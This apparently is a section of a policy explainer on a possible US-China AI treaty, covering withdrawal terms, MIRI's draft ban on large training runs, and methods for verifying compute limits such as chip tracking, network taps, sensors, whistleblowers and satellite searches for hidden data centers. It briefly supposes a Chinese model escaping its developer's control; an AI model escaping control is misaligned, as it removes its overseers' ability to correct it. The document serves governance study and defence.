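The last column uses an estimate from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR found that time horizons on its tasks, which mostly involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. They grow by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) over t months, which is 1.8 for three months and 3.2 for six. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026. If horizons kept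 doubling at that rate, they would reach about 48 hours after three months, 86 after six and 270 after a year.

These figures show how far a developer outside the treaty might advance while a member waits to leave. They assume that the trend continues and that the outsider keeps up with it. A member that has given notice should not advance this quickly, because it must obey the limits until it leaves.

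A long notice period for withdrawal gives the remaining members time to prepare or to change the departing state's mind, but it can harm a member that wants to leave because an outsider is catching up. Finke recommends four months, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data center, so that a member could respond to an outsider that had just begun building one. AI time horizons would grow by a factor of about 2.2 in that period. Four months is shorter than most notice periods, at the 28th percentile in a study of 86 international agreements. Finke would drop the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

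Leaving out a withdrawal clause would make exit difficult but not impossible. Under the law of treaties, a party usually can't quit a treaty that has no exit terms unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. An unforeseen, fundamental change in circumstances can sometimes justify leaving, and Finke suggests that an outsider's sudden chance to overtake the members might qualify.

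An AI treaty would also have to prevent a state from suspending its withdrawal and later counting the notice it had already served. North Korea gave notice under the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 and suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In 2003 it claimed that it needed to wait only one more day. An AI treaty could require a full new notice period whenever a state suspends or cancels its withdrawal. It could also require inspections to continue throughout the notice period, so that nobody could use the time to prepare a secret training run.

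### A narrow agreement or a treaty against superintelligence

Burnham's compact is close to the narrowest agreement that would still be useful. It covers incidents and safety standards and leaves the pace of development to others. Governments could add the safety documentation that OpenAI proposed in September for frontier training runs.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the American nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has drafted a far stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the US and China. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers think GPT-4's training used in 2022. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to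 detect. People could keep using existing AI systems that the coalition considered safe.

| | Narrow agreement | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learn from accidents and prevent common failures | Prevent superintelligence until the world can build it safely |
| What it limits | Unsafe practices | Computing power for training, and dangerous research |
| Essential members | None, though the US and China matter most | The US and China |
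| When the rules change | When experts update the standards | When experts agree that alignment methods work, misuse controls are strong and a monitored global project exists |
| Penalty for a breach | Mainly embarrassment | Sanctions, with force as a last resort |
| Effect of one major power leaving | The others lose information | The race could restart |

A narrow agreement would mostly change what governments know. If a Chinese model escaped its developer's control, American officials could learn what went wrong without having an accident of their own, and vice versa. Regular, honest reports might also raise q, each side's confidence in the other's restraint. But a government that received a report would still have the same reasons to race. It might even speed up, as in Ding's model, if the report revealed how advanced its rival was.

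The draft treaty would stop the race if states obeyed it. It would require them to give up most of what they hope to gain from more capable AI and to accept a risk of war over enforcement. These terms make sense if superintelligence would probably kill everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. A government that put the chance at 2 percent could reasonably decide that the treaty was more dangerous than superintelligence. The draft acknowledges that the political will does not yet exist.

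Incident reporting could come first and limits later. Governments that had exchanged incident reports for a year would have tested each other's honesty before risking anything larger. They could also agree beforehand on what kind of incident would bring them back to negotiate limits. The drawback is that, at the rate METR reports, AI time horizons would grow tenfold during that year.

### Why rivals might not sign or comply

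Amodei wrote that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead, creating significant national security risk." Finke cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. If the US stopped for a year and China did not, China would end the year about five months ahead.

A joint limit is also difficult because the leader and the follower want different limits. A freeze at current levels would keep China behind the US, while an equal cap would let China catch up. The same problem arose with battleships in the Washington Naval Treaty, which allowed Japan three tons for every five allowed to the US and to Britain. Japanese nationalists resented the ratio, and after failing to win equality, Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

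Distrust makes any bargain harder. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said the US had asked for AI talks because it feared losing the race, and that they expected Washington to tighten its controls on China's AI anyway. BigGo Finance reported that the US tightened its restrictions on chip exports shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. Berkowitz also saw no sign in September that China shared American companies' alarm about AI.

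A country could sign an agreement and still break it. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a large secret weapons program, which President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted in 1992. China would also have reasons to doubt US commitments. Two-thirds of the Senate must approve a formal treaty, while a later president could abandon a less formal agreement. The US has left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and has twice left the Paris climate agreement.

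### The replies

A mutual limit would not require the US to fall behind, so the argument from the American lead is a poor objection to it, though a persuasive one against slowing down alone. Amodei himself uses that argument to explain why democracies need an agreement with China. Nolan reports that some experts favor a deal like those on nuclear weapons, in which both sides accept limits and can check each other's compliance. The moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues also gives reason for hope, because in it a trailing state may prefer to pause if it expects the leader to pause safely.

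The US and China could also trade concessions to make up for their unequal positions. China might accept a cap that kept it slightly behind in exchange for access to American chips for ordinary commercial use. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists export controls among the issues that US-China dialogue must address, along with open-source models and China's access to American models. More chips would help China catch up quickly if the agreement collapsed, so the US would want to release them gradually and be able to stop deliveries after a breach.

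The choice of negotiators could also help. At AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, the US sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings calls a mismatch. Each side would need both, because the engineers who can define a training run can't promise to stop one.

Enemies have agreed to limits before, sometimes soon after a crisis. President Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war. The US and the Soviet Union set up a hotline eight months later, and within ten months of the crisis they and Britain had signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. The incident channel of September 2026 resembles the hotline, but the two governments behind it agreed to it without a comparable crisis.

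The precedent has limits. In 1962 both leaders saw the same danger and knew that either could cause it. Chinese leaders might see an American company's accident as an American problem, or as proof of American progress. The test ban also left out underground explosions, largely because the two sides could not agree on the inspections needed to detect them. Secret AI training, like an underground test, would be hard to detect without inspections.

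The hardest objection to answer is that states might cheat. A treaty has to ensure that the other parties can discover a breach before the cheat gains a decisive advantage, but it doesn't have to make cheating impossible. Suppose that advantage requires AI that can do a month of skilled work, about 170 hours, and the treaty holds every model at the November level of 27 hours. A state that secretly resumed development at METR's rate would reach 170 hours after 2.7 doublings, which would take between nine and ten months. The other parties would have to detect the breach, agree that it had happened and respond within that time. If the limit were 85 hours, they would have less than four months.

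## Checking compliance with an international agreement

In an assurance game, a state will hold back if it knows its rival is doing the same, but will race if it can't tell what the rival is doing. Verification, which means checking that the other party is keeping to an agreement, can give the state the confidence to hold back.

The two-firm example shows how reliable inspections have to be. When the shared harm h is 2, a player holds back only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Suppose a state initially puts that likelihood at 40 percent, and inspectors then find no violations. If the inspectors had an 80 percent chance of detecting a violation, the state's confidence rises to 77 percent and it holds back. With only a 20 percent chance of detection, its confidence rises to 45 percent and it races.

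### What inspectors need to establish

To enforce a limit on large-scale training, governments have to know where the AI chips are, what they are doing, and whether anyone has an undeclared data center. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, assume that each state would first declare its large computing clusters and what it ran on them. Inspectors would then have to confirm four things:

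- the declared work is what the chips really did;
- that work obeyed the rules;
- the declared clusters did no other large-scale work;
- there are no large undeclared clusters.

A state that meant to cheat would choose the violation inspectors were least likely to notice, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance of detecting that violation. If inspectors would catch 90 percent of false declarations but only 30 percent of hidden data centers, they would have about a 30 percent chance of catching a cheating state, and better checks on declarations would add almost nothing.

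Baker and colleagues consider only computing work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, partly because checking anything smaller would mean intruding on ordinary computers. They reviewed the research literature and interviewed 18 specialists in fields such as computer security, hardware and international relations, asking them to point out errors and gaps or to answer narrower technical questions. Many of the designs they considered had not yet been built, so their conclusions are informed judgments, which are better evidence of what might work than of how well it would work against a determined government.

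### Six layers of checks

The paper groups the main tools into six layers. Any one layer, if complete, could in principle cover all four points, and using several would provide backup if one failed.

Security features inside AI chips would give inspectors the most direct view of the chips' work. Secure boot, for example, restricts a chip to approved system software. That software could record the chip's work and sign a certificate showing which code and data produced a model, so inspectors could detect false declarations and undeclared work in known data centers. Manufacturers could also design chips that won't run forbidden work anywhere, including in hidden data centers. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced chips with related features, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions could withstand a hostile state. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's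 versions of this technology in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair flawed hardware after selling it, and replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. On-chip records would expose a developer's most sensitive work unless the chips kept them encrypted and released only agreed results.

Network taps are separate devices that record a random sample of the data passing between AI chips or servers, so inspectors don't have to rely on the chips themselves. They compare the sample with what the declared work should have produced. Taps can reveal false declarations and large undeclared jobs in known data centers. Engineers could add simple taps to existing equipment, but capturing all the traffic between chips would require new networking hardware. Taps are also intrusive because they read the data itself, so both governments would have to examine each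 device to make sure it couldn't be used for spying or sabotage.

Analog sensors measure properties such as power use and temperature. Inspectors would use these measurements to estimate how much computing a data center had done and compare that with the declared work. A large unexplained remainder would suggest a violation. They would also rerun random parts of the declared training on a secure cluster to see whether the results matched. The sensors reveal less than taps do, but rerunning the work requires the developer's code and data. Researchers still have to solve several problems in interpreting the measurements, and inspectors might need millions of sensors. Precision is also limited. If inspectors could account for 95 percent of the work in a data center with 100,000 chips, the remainder would equal the output of 5,000 chips, which counts as large-scale under the paper's definition.

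Network taps and sensors cannot find undeclared data centers. To cover those sites, both methods would also need either inspectors who track samples of chips from the factory to their destruction or servers that block prohibited work.

Whistleblower programs need no new technology, so governments could start them soon. Employees would see in confidence what their employer had declared and would meet regularly with inspectors, to whom they could report any of the four kinds of violation. Inspectors would ask narrow questions to limit what employees revealed about anything else. A program's effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4. If that many people knew about a violation and each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one did would be 94 percent. With 30 people,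 it would be 26 percent. Baker and colleagues therefore warn that whistleblowing could become less effective as AI takes over more of the engineering.

Interviews can reach employees who would not come forward themselves. Inspectors would ask about possible violations and look for inconsistencies between the answers. Interviews are also available early and can cover every kind of violation. An agreed list of questions would protect unrelated secrets. Nobody knows how often interviews would expose a coordinated lie. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

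National intelligence agencies are the last of the six layers. They already exist, can look for any kind of violation, and don't need the other state's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from them. But spying is the most adversarial layer, and other countries may be unable to check the evidence it produces.

### Checks between the United States and China

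Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest reading *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* as an answer to how the American and Chinese governments could check on each other. They assume that a state might spend billions of dollars on AI and potentially billions more on secretly breaking the agreement. To counter such a state, they want checks that make violations far harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long, so that a three-month run would take over 25 years.

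Scher and Thiergart's most practical proposal uses little technology. Each state would register its AI chips, and inspectors would visit the data centers, count a random sample of the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. Scher and Thiergart estimate that most of these measures would take less than a year or two to prepare. However, governments would have to admit foreign inspectors to some of their most sensitive buildings.

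Chips could also report their location remotely by answering timed signals from servers in known places. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,500 kilometers away. This would reveal only a rough location, so it is less intrusive than a visit. Scher and Thiergart expect the method to take two to four years to develop, mainly because each chip needs a well-protected digital key to prove its identity.

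Compliance checks would focus on tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centers. The world has tens of thousands of data centers, most of which probably contain no AI chips, but fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they could limit how the chips communicate. A data center might divide its chips into groups of 128 that exchange data quickly within the group but slowly with anything outside it. Each group could still answer users' questions, but the groups couldn't work together efficiently on a large training run. Inspectors could confirm the arrangement by looking at the equipment, without seeing any code. However, the limits might also prevent legitimate uses that move a lot of data, such as generating video.

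Both reports regard whistleblowers and interviews as early options and expect the technical tools to need years of work. They differ on how much monitoring would be enough. Baker and colleagues exclude small clusters from monitoring. Scher and Thiergart warn that governments may have to include them, because developers are getting better at training one model across many sites. Scher and Thiergart also have less confidence in power measurements, unless inspectors have first recorded an approved program's power use. They are still hopeful about an agreement that governments need soon, because inspectors with enough physical access can often do without advanced technology.

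### Looking for undeclared data centers

Hidden data centers are probably the hardest part of checking compliance. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that governments could monitor known data centers and track new chips even under a strict limit, but that the search for hidden data centers would eventually fail as the limit became stricter.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI, which used public sources to locate the data centers housing 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. Epoch AI looked only for large data centers, so a government with inspectors and spies should find many more. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly a million chips might remain unaccounted for.

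Satellites can reliably find a data center that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because its cooling equipment is distinctive. This estimate comes from a single analysis of public images, in which a computer program identified every data center above that size and missed every one below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the analysis assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. If a state is, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a secret facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

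Whether satellites are enough to check compliance depends on how much computation the treaty allows for training a model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty sets the limit at 10²⁴ calculations. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, 10,000 H100 chips would reach that in about three days, so satellites could not enforce the limit alone. Other proposals set the limit as high as 10²⁷, which would take the same chips almost eight years. A higher limit is much easier to check, but it also allows more dangerous models.

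The search also gets harder as training methods improve. If training efficiency triples each year, a project that takes 90,000 chips today will take 10,000 in two years, about the smallest number that satellites can reliably find. Baker and colleagues therefore expect verification to give society time to prepare its defenses, but not to prevent dangerous training forever.

Tracking new chips would make the search easier, and it looks feasible because few companies make advanced chips and their memory. If every new chip went straight to a monitored data center, inspectors would only have to look for chips made before the treaty. The longer governments waited to sign, the more of those chips there would be to find.

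### Progress in 2026

Much of the recent progress on tracking chips came from American efforts to stop smuggling. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 of Nvidia's data center chips now use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers prove a chip's identity and location. That is about 0.5 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of the worldwide total. On November 30, Nvidia said it would require the tool for companies outside the United States that rent out its chips.

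Congress was also considering the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to use inspections, company attestations or timed signals to detect smuggling. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster that the company could meet them. Foster's account is secondhand, but it fits with a demonstration of timed location checks on H100s described in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026).

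The wording of the Chip Security Act could matter as much as the technology. The March version called for "periodic" inspections, but Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that they should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are. That version also gave the government up to a year after passage to impose the requirements.

These tools, which help one country enforce its own export rules, suggest that location checks are practical. For a treaty, however, China would have to trust software from an American company or supply an alternative that the US trusted, and American data centers would have to accept the same checks. Location checks also don't show what a chip is doing.

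*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a whole cluster and the outside world, which would give inspectors raw evidence for checking declared work. As the title suggests, the two sides would not need a processor they both trusted, which was one of the harder requirements in earlier designs. The method is not designed to find undeclared computing power.

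Other parts of the technology are less advanced. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found in April that treaty proposals still depended on tools that were not ready, including meters inside chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. In at least one small pilot of confidential testing, reported by Baker and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run safety tests using security features in existing hardware. All the participants wanted the pilot to succeed, so it provides little evidence of how the method would perform between rivals.

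### How imperfect checks add up

Several mediocre checks can make a good system if they fail for different reasons. If each check independently has a 50 percent chance of finding a hidden data center within a year, the chance that all n checks miss it is 0.5ⁿ. At least one of three checks would therefore find it about 88 percent of the time.

Now suppose that every check relies on the same registry of chips, and there is a 37.5 percent chance that a gap in the registry makes them all useless. If the registry is sound, each check independently works 80 percent of the time. A single check still succeeds with probability 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, but n checks together succeed with probability 0.625 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ).

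| Number of checks | Chance of detection if independent | Chance of detection if all use the same registry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 60% |
| 3 | 88% | 62% |
| 6 | 98% | 62% |

If every check depends on the registry, the chance of detecting a violation can't exceed 62.5 percent, however many checks governments add. If governments already have three such checks, a whistleblower program that doesn't rely on the registry and detects violations half the time would raise the chance from 62 to 81 percent.

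Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as "largely independent", so some may share weaknesses. Whistleblowing and interviews, for example, both depend on employees who know about the violation. But the layers that rely on people also help protect the technical ones, because a state would need people to tamper with chips or sensors, and any of them might reveal it.

Detection also has to be quick. If discovery is equally likely at any time, three independent checks that together have an 88 percent chance of detecting a breach within a year have only a 50 percent chance of detecting it within four months. In the earlier example of a treaty that let AI models do up to 85 hours of skilled work, the other parties had less than four months to discover a breach and respond.

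More checks also produce more false alarms. If each of six independent checks wrongly flags an honest state in 5 percent of years, there will be at least one false alarm in 26 percent of years. A government that resumed racing after every alarm would soon destroy the agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest that a government first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, and only later demand a temporary shutdown of the suspect cluster or impose partial penalties.

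### Protecting secrets

An inspector can count missiles without learning how to build one, but it is harder to check what an AI developer is doing without seeing its code or weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anyone who copied the weights could run the model. A treaty that required states to reveal them might therefore help a rival catch up, and a leading state would be unlikely to sign it.

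The locations of chips are less sensitive. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and a list of data centers would probably help a rival less than a copy of a leading model would. For information about how developers use chips, both reports propose secure clusters that the two sides trust. In Baker and colleagues' version, the inspecting state supplies and operates the computers, so it can trust the result. The inspected state controls everything that leaves the building, so it can limit the output to a simple pass or fail.

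A check that reports only "pass" or "fail" protects secrets well, but a "fail" alone would give other governments little reason to believe an accusation. Human inspectors could investigate further, but they would remember any secrets they saw. AI inspectors might eventually do the same work and then have their memories erased, if both governments could trust them. An international agency running the inspections would have less reason than a rival government to steal secrets, but it would lack that government's intelligence service.

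States also have to decide how much to reveal about the checks. If the designs are public, both sides can test them and look for hidden functions, but a potential violator can study them too. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some methods and keeping others secret.

### Why capability is harder to check than computing power

If inspectors know which chips a data center ran, how many, and for how long, they can calculate an upper limit on the computing it did without relying on the developer's claims. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, so a data center that ran 1,000 of them for 30 days performed at most about 2.6 × 10²⁴ calculations.

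Checking a limit on what models can do requires the same knowledge of chips and data centers, since inspectors can't test a model they don't know exists. They must also make sure the model they test is the one the developer uses, and they need a test that measures the right ability. If a model fails to carry out a cyberattack, it may be incapable of one, or the testers may have given it poor instructions. The developer might also improve the model later with more training or better tools, so inspectors would have to test it again. Scher and Thiergart think secure hardware could help establish which model inspectors are testing, but they warn that the science of evaluation is still at an early stage and that evaluations may not be able to measure many important properties.

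OpenAI's proposed limit on perplexity falls between the two. Inspectors could calculate the figure exactly, but only with access to the model.
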